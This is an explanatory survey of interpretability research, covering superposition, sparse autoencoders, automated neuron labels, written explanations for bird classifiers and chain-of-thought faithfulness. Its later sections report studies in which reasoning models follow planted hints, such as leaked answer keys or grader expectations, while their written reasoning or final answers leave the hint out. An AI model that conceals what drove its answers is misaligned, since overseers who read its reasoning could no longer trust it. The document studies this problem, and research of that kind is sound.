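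## When one neuron carries several meanings

A short label works only for a unit that responds mainly to one thing, and many units don't. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons like these are called polysemantic. Labelling the language model's neuron "Korean text" would be wrong for most of what activates it, and a label listing all four kinds of input wouldn't show which kind had activated it on a given occasion.

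Some neurons in image networks have one clear meaning. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which also develops the most widely used explanation for this.

### Three features in two neurons

A feature is a direction that stands for one concept. If each feature had its own neuron, a network could store only as many features as it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more than that by letting the directions overlap, which works as long as few features are active at once.

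Suppose a network has to store three features in two neurons, whose activations may be negative in this example. It gives the features three directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature active with strength 1 adds its direction to the activations of the two neurons. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds up the products.

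If only feature 1 is active, the activations are (1, 0). Feature 1 then correctly reads 1, but features 2 and 3 each read −0.5, although neither is present. These false readings are called interference. They are harmless here because they are negative, so the next layer can set them to zero. If features 1 and 2 are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both features read only 0.5. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

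The first neuron has a weight of 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. An activation of −0.5 could come from feature 2 or feature 3, and only the second neuron's activation can distinguish the two. The features are distinct, but they don't each lie along a separate neuron.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 1 in 100 inputs with an active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, 4 in 7 do, and the readings are wrong more often than right.

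Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their toy networks compress a list x of feature values into a shorter list h and then try to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ contains the same weights as W, applied in the opposite direction, and b is a list of constants. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more important features counting for more.

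When the features were active all the time, the networks kept the most important ones, each in its own dimension, and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions. Five features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Without the cut-off at zero, storing extra features this way never helps, because nothing removes the interference.

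So superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. Their main experiments also used features that occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that most research on superposition has made the same assumption, and they argue that correlations between features change the geometry. In the triangle, for example, if features 1 and 2 nearly always occurred together, the network would nearly always read them at half strength, and another arrangement would work better.

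### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. For example, two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) fit into two neurons without interference, yet each neuron responds to both. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron, reversing the kind of rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet. In the second case, the network doesn't represent features as directions. In the third, its representations combine parts without containing distinct features.

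Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they tried to train language models without superposition. They forced activations to be sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time so that directions could not overlap, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

To explain this, they imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common situations, A to D, and a different word follows each. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the neuron is on only in situation A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about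 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, so training favours it. (Weight-sparse training, described earlier, mainly restricts the connections instead.)

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues then left the model as it was and looked for the features afterwards, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

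fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, eᵢ is the list of weights that detects it, and b and cᵢ are constants. The list of directions is the dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

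The penalty leads the autoencoder towards the right directions. In the two-neuron example, when only feature 2 is active, x = (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains d₂ can rebuild x perfectly with one feature of strength 1, which gives a penalty of λ. A dictionary made of the neurons' own axes can also rebuild x perfectly, but it needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which gives a higher penalty of 1.37λ.

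The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate the strength of features. If λ = 0.1 and a feature's true strength is 1, a learned strength of 1 gives a total loss of 0.1, while 0.95 gives a lower loss of 0.0975 (0.0025 in reconstruction error and 0.095 in penalty). Many later autoencoders, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input.

Interference also remains a problem. If features 1 and 2 are both active and the encoder detects them with their own directions, it outputs 0.5 for each, and the decoder rebuilds only half of the activation.

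The loss does not measure meaning or what the model does next with the activation. Bricken and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the features' effects on the model's output, which were not used to find the features, can serve as an independent check on them.

### From one layer to large models

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, training their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable, and that several features were specific causal units that matched no single neuron. Similar features appeared in different models, which they took as a sign that features exist beyond any one model, but they didn't claim that the model is really made of features. They also looked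 for a simple number for judging whether an autoencoder was working, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

The following year, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model, and again reported many interpretable features, including some that seemed relevant to safety. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the drawbacks that have since become clearer. The dictionary never rebuilds the activation exactly, and the leftover part has no interpretation. One feature may split into several in a larger dictionary. A feature may also absorb some of the cases another should cover, so that a feature for animals, say, stays inactive on the word "zebra" because a zebra feature covers it. Methods that start from labelled examples of a concept often do better at practical tasks.

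### Labels written by a language model

The directions in a dictionary come without names, and nobody can name hundreds of thousands of them by hand. Neurons pose the same problem, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights.

In this method, GPT-4 first reads passages that strongly activate the neuron and proposes a label. It then uses only the label to predict how active the neuron will be at each token of a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example of a neuron labeled as one that "fires when referring to movies, characters,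 and entertainment".

GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons. In its post of the same title, OpenAI reported that labels scored higher when GPT-4 revised them after coming up with counterexamples, or when a larger model wrote them, but that people still wrote better labels. The vast majority of GPT-4's labels scored poorly, and only about 1,700 reached 0.8. The method also worked less well on larger models. Automatic labels have since improved. A later system labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on a sample its labels scored 0.61, slightly higher than the 0.55 for human labels.

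A label can score highly even if it names only something correlated with what the neuron detects. Suppose a neuron responds to any word that follows "Dr". In the passages that activate it most, all those words are surnames, so the label "surnames" correctly predicts the neuron's responses. Random passages contain few other surnames, so the label makes few mistakes there either. The error would show only where a surname doesn't follow "Dr", as in "the Smith family", and the test passages may not include such a case.

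*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical example of how a partly wrong label can get a perfect score. The score is based on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", the label is wrong about half of what it covers. But if one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, and when none does, the score can be perfect.

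The score also takes no account of the neuron's effect on the output, so a neuron with no effect can have a perfect score.

### Checking the labels in both directions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons chosen at random from those whose labels had scored at least 0.8, which put the labels among the best 0.6%. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each in a sentence. If the label is right, all 20 should activate the neuron. The researchers also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether it fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

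Only 64% of the examples that fit a label activated its neuron (the precision), and only 50% of the text that activated a neuron fit its label (the recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled as detecting colours was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the real labels contain information. However, the original score was almost uncorrelated with F1 among these 300 labels (−0.1).

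Bills and colleagues claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, and a label written from the strongest examples may well miss the faint ones. That could explain much of the low recall, but not the low precision. For precision, even faint activations counted in the label's favour, and more than a third of the examples still produced none.

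Single neurons may have been the wrong thing to label. Huang and colleagues therefore took groups of neurons with similar labels and trained a simple classifier to detect the labelled concept from their combined activations. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons in the group | F1, neurons with matching labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
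| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Larger groups did better, but with 16 neurons the labels hardly mattered, because almost any 16 neurons carried enough information for a trained classifier to detect the concept. We would expect this if concepts are spread over many neurons.

The causal test used tasks that GPT-2 XL can do. For example, it completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron stands for the year, copying in its activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues tried such swaps for a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, which together cover 27% of all the labels. For each concept, they swapped the activations of the neurons with the best-scoring labels. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons and with the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept's words.

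Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random on most tasks, with numbers the one exception. Choosing them by their activations worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in any task.

The last result is weaker evidence against the labels than it looks, because the test required the answer to switch completely. A neuron that makes one of many small contributions to the answer would fail even if its label were perfect. The comparison between ways of choosing neurons is stronger evidence against the labels. The network had neurons that carried these concepts, but using the labels to find them would have worked little better than guessing.

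Some of the trouble comes from the labels' vague wording. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say what would count against a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language might be better than English. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later obtained explanations of this kind for single weights, as rules written in short Python functions.

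### Features of a network that has learned nothing

The features of a sparse autoencoder are often easier to label than neurons, as we would expect if polysemantic neurons cause poor labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether this shows that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, as Adebayo and colleagues did in their test of heatmaps.

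They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. They used fully trained models, models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and models as they were before the first training step. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that first represents the token, and drew new noise every time the token appeared.

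A Llama model wrote a label for each of 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then given passages in which some tokens were marked, correctly or incorrectly, as activating the feature, and used the label to judge which markings were correct. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

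Even in a network with random weights, the word "papers" produces much the same activations each time it appears, so there is a direction for "papers" that an autoencoder can find. Heap and colleagues list a feature from an untrained model that responds to this word. The feature's label is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything.

Heap and colleagues offer evidence that autoencoders don't fail on trained models. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. In trained models, features became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if those layers deal with more abstract things. In random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that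 were both widely spread and well labelled. Heap and colleagues call this measure preliminary. They criticise the average label score because it misses this difference entirely, and they recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomly weighted ones.

### Different features from different seeds

Another way to test a dictionary is to train it again and see whether the same features appear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For one block of neurons in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between seeds. They found similar disagreement across three language models, two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more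 consistent than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity.

A feature that appears in only one dictionary may still be valid. Suppose one run produces a single feature for days of the week and another produces seven, one for each day. Both can rebuild the activations well, and both sets of labels can be accurate. But neither dictionary should be treated as the definitive list of features the model uses, and a feature missing from a dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

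Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Many defenders of autoencoders could accept that, since Bricken and colleagues had already left open whether features are more than a convenient description. But this view makes the causal tests more important, because if there are many good ways to divide up an activation, the argument for any particular feature has to come from what happens when someone changes it.

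### Selective features with little effect

Such changes can work, as they did in the Dallas experiment with the feature for "Texas", which came from a method related to the sparse autoencoder, but other results are less clear-cut.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 small as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Many of the features were very selective, each responding much more when one particular name was the answer. The model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, were on average 3.73 higher for the right name than for the wrong one. Ablating a selective feature reduced this gap by about 0.7 when that feature's name was the answer. But with fifteen of these features ablated together, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of the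 sentences.

The features therefore contribute to the answer without being necessary for it. The fifteen features explained only 31% of the variation in the activations, while the whole dictionary explained 99.7%, so the name could easily be represented elsewhere. The more selective features also tended to have less effect, with a correlation of −0.56. Morcos and colleagues found something similar for selective units in image networks. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still responded to their names but affected the answer much less. A feature's label may thus pass every check on when the feature is active and still be misleading about what it does. The study covers one task, 16 names and one small model, so its numbers are weak evidence about other cases.

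### Back to plain neurons

The case for learned features rests on the belief that neurons make poor units of explanation, which Arora and colleagues partly dispute. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that select the correct verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence patterns, they found a circuit using 300 sentence pairs, then used 40 other pairs to test whether it was sufficient and necessary for the model's preference for the correct form. They ablated components by replacing their activations with averages.

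Earlier comparisons had found that circuits of neurons need far more parts than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices. The first was to measure the output of each block of neurons, after a final matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves, before that matrix, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the function that turns a neuron's sum into its activation applies to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special, while no such step singles out the axes of the output.

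The second choice was how to score each neuron's importance. A method derived from relevance propagation replaced Integrated Gradients. It treats the non-linear steps as fixed for the current input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, and the neurons did as well as the features. Using neurons also requires no autoencoder and leaves no leftover part to explain.

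Arora and colleagues then repeated the task of naming the capital of the state that a city is in. They found small sets of neurons that appear to map the city to the state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. The neurons are part of the model itself, whereas the "Texas" feature belonged to a substitute model.

This doesn't make the neurons monosemantic, because a small circuit on a narrow task can be built from polysemantic parts. In the example with three features in two neurons, suppose the test inputs only ever contain feature 1 or nothing. The second neuron is always at 0, and the first is at 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it isn't. A circuit containing only the first neuron would pass both of Arora and colleagues' tests, and "feature 1" would look like a perfect label for it. Its responses to features 2 and 3 would show only on inputs that contain them. Similarly,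 sentences built from four patterns are unlikely to bring out everything that a neuron in Llama responds to.

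## Written reasons for a decision

Heatmaps, circuits and labelled features leave the reader to work out why a network gave a particular answer. Many users would rather have a written reason. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) described what they believed was the first deep network to write reasons for its own image classifications.

### A bird classifier that gives reasons

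Their system used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, each with five descriptions written by people. It works in four steps:

1. An image classifier turns the photograph into a list of 8,192 numbers and uses them to predict the species. It is right 84% of the time.
2. A text generator receives these numbers together with the predicted species.
3. The generator computes a probability for every possible next word. It consists of two LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that keep a running memory of a sequence. The first takes in the previous word, and the second combines the result with the picture's numbers and the species.
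4. The program picks a word according to these probabilities, feeds it back in and repeats until the sentence ends.

The program adds a fixed opening that names the species. For a Kentucky warbler, the rest of the sentence was "this is a yellow bird with a black cheek patch and a black crown".

Training the generator minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = −Σ log p(next word | earlier words, picture, species) − λ × p(species | generated sentence)

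The first term is small when the generator gives a high probability to the words that people used for that picture. For example, if the next word in a description is "red", it adds 0.69 to the loss when the generator gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

This term alone would produce plain descriptions, because the people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds, not explaining a classification. "A white bird with grey wings" may be accurate, but it fits many species. For the second term, the generator produces its own sentence, and another network predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward is the probability this network assigns to the correct species. Training makes highly rewarded sentences more likely, which favours details that distinguish species.

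### How the sentences scored

Hendricks and colleagues compared five versions of the generator. The first score below, CIDEr, measures how many word sequences a sentence shares with human descriptions of the same picture, giving rare sequences more weight. The second score compares the sentence with descriptions of the whole species in the same way. For the last column, two experienced bird watchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 pictures by how well they explained the classification.

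| Version of the generator | Match with the picture's descriptions | Match with the species' descriptions | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, species and reward | 56.7 | 52.25 | 2.78 |
| Species only | 43.8 | 42.60 | 2.92 |
| Picture and species, no reward | 44.7 | 40.86 | 2.97 |
| Picture only | 42.0 | 35.3 | 3.11 |
| Picture and reward, no species | 51.9 | 43.61 | 3.22 |

Ranking the sentences at random would give each version an average rank of 3. The full system came first in every column, but its lead with the bird watchers was small. The version that receives only the species, and so writes the same sentence for every bird of that species, came second. If experts rank a sentence written without the picture almost as highly as the full system's, their ranking can't show that the best sentences report what the classifier used in the picture.

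### Colours that aren't in the picture

The species-only version describes every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, including one whose photograph shows none. The full system can make the same kind of mistake. Birds of one species share many attributes, so the generator can learn to predict words from the species without using the picture. The reward doesn't prevent this, because the network that computes it receives only the sentence.

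Hendricks and colleagues showed that the label influences the sentence by giving the generator the wrong label. With the label "painted bunting", a very colourful species, the sentences for a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole each named colours that weren't in the bird's picture. The picture still had some effect, since the colours given for the oriole, red and yellow, were close to its real yellow-orange.

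Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, added a check for such errors. The 2016 generator writes 100 candidate sentences for a picture, and a program splits them into phrases such as "red beak". An existing network finds the region that best fits each phrase and scores the fit. These scores are hard to compare across phrases. A belly has a less definite shape than an eye, so a correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye". Another network, the phrase-critic, therefore converts the phrases, regions and scores into one score for the whole sentence.

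The phrase-critic learns from pairs of sentences, one correct and one with altered details, such as "black head" in place of "red head". Its loss for each pair is

max(0, score of the false sentence − score of the true sentence + 1)

If the true sentence scores 2 and the false one 1.5, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero only when the true sentence scores at least 1 point higher. Finally, the system discards the clumsiest candidates and picks the highest-scoring of the rest.

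In a test on 2,000 pictures, people judged whether each phrase was true of the bird. The share of sentences with no false phrase rose from 52.10% to 61.97% according to the paper's table, or from 51.49% to 59.67% according to its text. Either way, about two in five sentences still contained a false phrase. In one picture, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the system described its beak as red.

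### Justification and introspection

Even if the check worked perfectly and every sentence was true of its picture, a sentence could still be wrong about the classifier. In 2016 Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which describe how a model reached its output, from justifications, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. For example, "This is a western grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspective, while "This is a western grebe because it has red eyes" is a justification. They chose to produce justifications, which they thought would be more useful to people who don't know how vision systems work.

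Two toy classifiers show what a justification leaves out. Let r be 1 if the bird has a red eye and n be 1 if it has a long neck.

Classifier A: grebe score = r

Classifier B: grebe score = n

A photograph of a grebe with both features gives r = n = 1, so both classifiers output "western grebe". A text generator like the one above receives the same picture features and label in both cases, so it writes the same sentence. If the sentence mentions the red eye, it is right about A and wrong about B. Editing the photograph to make the eye brown would reveal the difference, because A's score would fall to 0 and B's would stay at 1.

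The 2018 system also writes sentences about why a bird isn't some other species. It looks for a phrase that is typical of the other species but fits the picture badly. For example, it may write that the bird isn't a red-faced cormorant because it doesn't have a long flat bill. This again states a fact about birds, and the method doesn't test whether a long flat bill would have changed the classifier's answer.

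In *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019) argue that we can't know whether text from a separate black-box generator reflects the classifier's inference, even if the two networks share features. They instead build a plainer written account directly from the classifier's filters. For each class, they record the five filters in the last convolutional layer that are most often active. For a new picture, they list up to three active filters from the predicted class's five, with labels written by a person. For a picture of a sorrel horse, the list included "animal legs" and "animals, furs or brown".

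This account is at least about the network. In a check on one class, removing the class's frequently active filters lowered accuracy much faster than removing random ones. But a filter can be active and typical of its class without affecting this particular answer, and the labels can have all the faults described in the previous two sections. The main evaluation measured plausibility by asking people whether the labels matched the picture and the predicted class, and 75% and 70% of the answers, respectively, were yes.

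### Reasons that people wrote

Language models can give reasons in far more varied language, and they learned to do so largely from people. In some datasets, a person reads a question and the correct answer, then writes a short rationale or marks the words that support it. A model trained on such data learns to produce similar rationales. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that this amounts to imitating how humans explain human decisions, and asks whether the models also explain their own.

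One task for a model is to judge whether "a woman is making music" follows from "a woman is playing the violin". A person might explain that playing the violin is a way of making music. A model could reach the same answer because the two sentences share most of their words. Mu and Andreas found crude rules of this kind in networks for this task. If the model had learned from human rationales, it might still write the sentence about violins. Its rationale would match the human one almost perfectly but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Agreement with human rationales therefore measures plausibility, and a model whose rationale accurately described its word-matching rule would score badly.

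*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures faithfulness and human alignment separately. A model must edit an input so that its own prediction changes. For example, it might replace "dull" with "gripping" in a film review that it had judged negative. The edit is faithful if the model's prediction changes. Human alignment measures how far the evidence overlaps with the words that people marked.

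Plausible reasons can also do harm by increasing people's confidence. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, cite the psychologist Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think it is more likely to be true.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought are called reasoning models. Unlike the sentence about the bird, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because a transformer computes each new token from all the earlier ones. But the answer may also draw directly on the question, in ways that do not appear in the chain of thought.

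One test is to add something to the prompt that is likely to change the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues did this by including worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or by attributing an answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, while their chains of thought gave other reasons.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

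Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint read "A Stanford professor who is an expert in [subject] believes the answer is [target]". A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. The faithfulness rate is then

influential hints that the reasoning acknowledges / all influential hints

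If a model switches on 30 questions and acknowledges the hint in 12 of them, its rate is 40%.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 such switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often. Young also tried a second method, which counted any text containing certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and passed the rest to a panel of three language models. The sixth hint is missing from the table because it only reordered the options, which added no text to search for.

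| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the hint was an expert's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model disclosed its reasons about half the time, while the second method counted it as doing so nearly always. This is probably in part because the second method accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain of thought that includes "the professor thinks it's B, but let me check" and then argues for B on other grounds meets the looser standard but may fail the stricter one.

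The acknowledgement rate also depends on how the hints are worded, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the gap.

The rate also counts every switch as an effect of the hint. Some models may change their answers for other reasons. If such a model switches at random from the correct answer to one of the other three, it will choose the hinted one a third of the time. An explanation that omits the hint is not at fault in those cases.

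Readers who see only the final answer learn much less about the hints. A keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they recognise. But the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so many final answers may have omitted the hint simply because they were short.

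When a hint changes a model's answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the chain of thought leaves out something important. Mentioning the hint is much weaker evidence that the chain of thought is accurate, since the rest of it may still be wrong. Researchers plant hints because they know what the hint did, whereas *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out that the rest of the process may be too complex to determine. The results may not carry over to ordinary influences that nobody planted.

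### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Another approach changes the chain of thought instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a language model of 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, the text probably didn't determine the answer.

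In a second experiment, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%. This wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead, which shows that its answer depended on the written reasoning.

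Results varied greatly between tasks. The truncation score below is roughly the share of shortened chains of thought that led to a different answer than the full chain did.

| Task | Truncation score | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% → 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% → 66% |
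| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% → 96% |

The model hardly used its reasoning on the school science questions, presumably because it could answer them without it. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can rely on its chain of thought without benefiting from it.

Using a larger model had a similar effect to asking an easier question. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can more often produce the answer without reasoning first. They tested ordinary chat models from 2023, so their results are little evidence about present reasoning models, but the same explanation would apply to any question that is easy for a model.

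Two further experiments tested whether the text had hidden uses. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that extra tokens only give the model more room to compute, regardless of their content. Accuracy stayed about the same when another language model paraphrased the reasoning, so the model probably didn't rely on information encoded in its exact wording that a human reader would miss.

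*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) notes that if altering a model's written reasoning changes its answer, this indicates that the model isn't ignoring the text. In that paper, models split a question into smaller ones, and corrupting this reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought. But a model can depend on text that misstates why the model wrote it. For example, a hint might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for B and then answer B because of that argument. The chain of thought would pass this test, because deleting the argument changes the answer, but it would fail the hint test, because it never mentions the hint.

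An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model might reach its answer before writing anything and then accurately describe how it did so. Lanham and colleagues accept that they can't know whether a chain of thought is faithful to the model's internal process without independent knowledge of that process. Results are also harder to interpret because broken reasoning is an unusual input. Accuracy fell slightly on some tasks when dots replaced the text, possibly because the model's training data contained nothing like them. Hooker and colleagues raised the same problem about blanked-out pixels. More recent work, such as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), corrupts single steps and also examines the model's internal states as it reasons.

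### Predicting the next answer

If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Weld and Bansal call a system intelligible if a user can answer such what-if questions about it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same criterion for explanations, so a faithful one should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

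In 2023 Chen and colleagues measured how well a model's explanations help readers predict its answers to related questions. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. Its answer was yes, and its explanation was that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered no when asked. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave the wrong idea of how the model would answer the second question.

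For each explanation, language models wrote related questions. People then judged which answer the explanation implied, if any. Precision is the share of implied answers that the model being explained gave. If an explanation implies an answer to eight of ten questions, and the model gives the implied answer to six of those eight, its precision is 75%.

On yes-or-no questions that needed several facts, reasoning before answering brought no clear advantage over explaining the answer afterwards. GPT-4's precision was 81.1% when it reasoned first and 83.9% when it explained itself afterwards. For the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 77.3% and 76.8%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The lack of a clear advantage is more informative because the test does detect bad explanations. Precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model defend the answer it had rejected.

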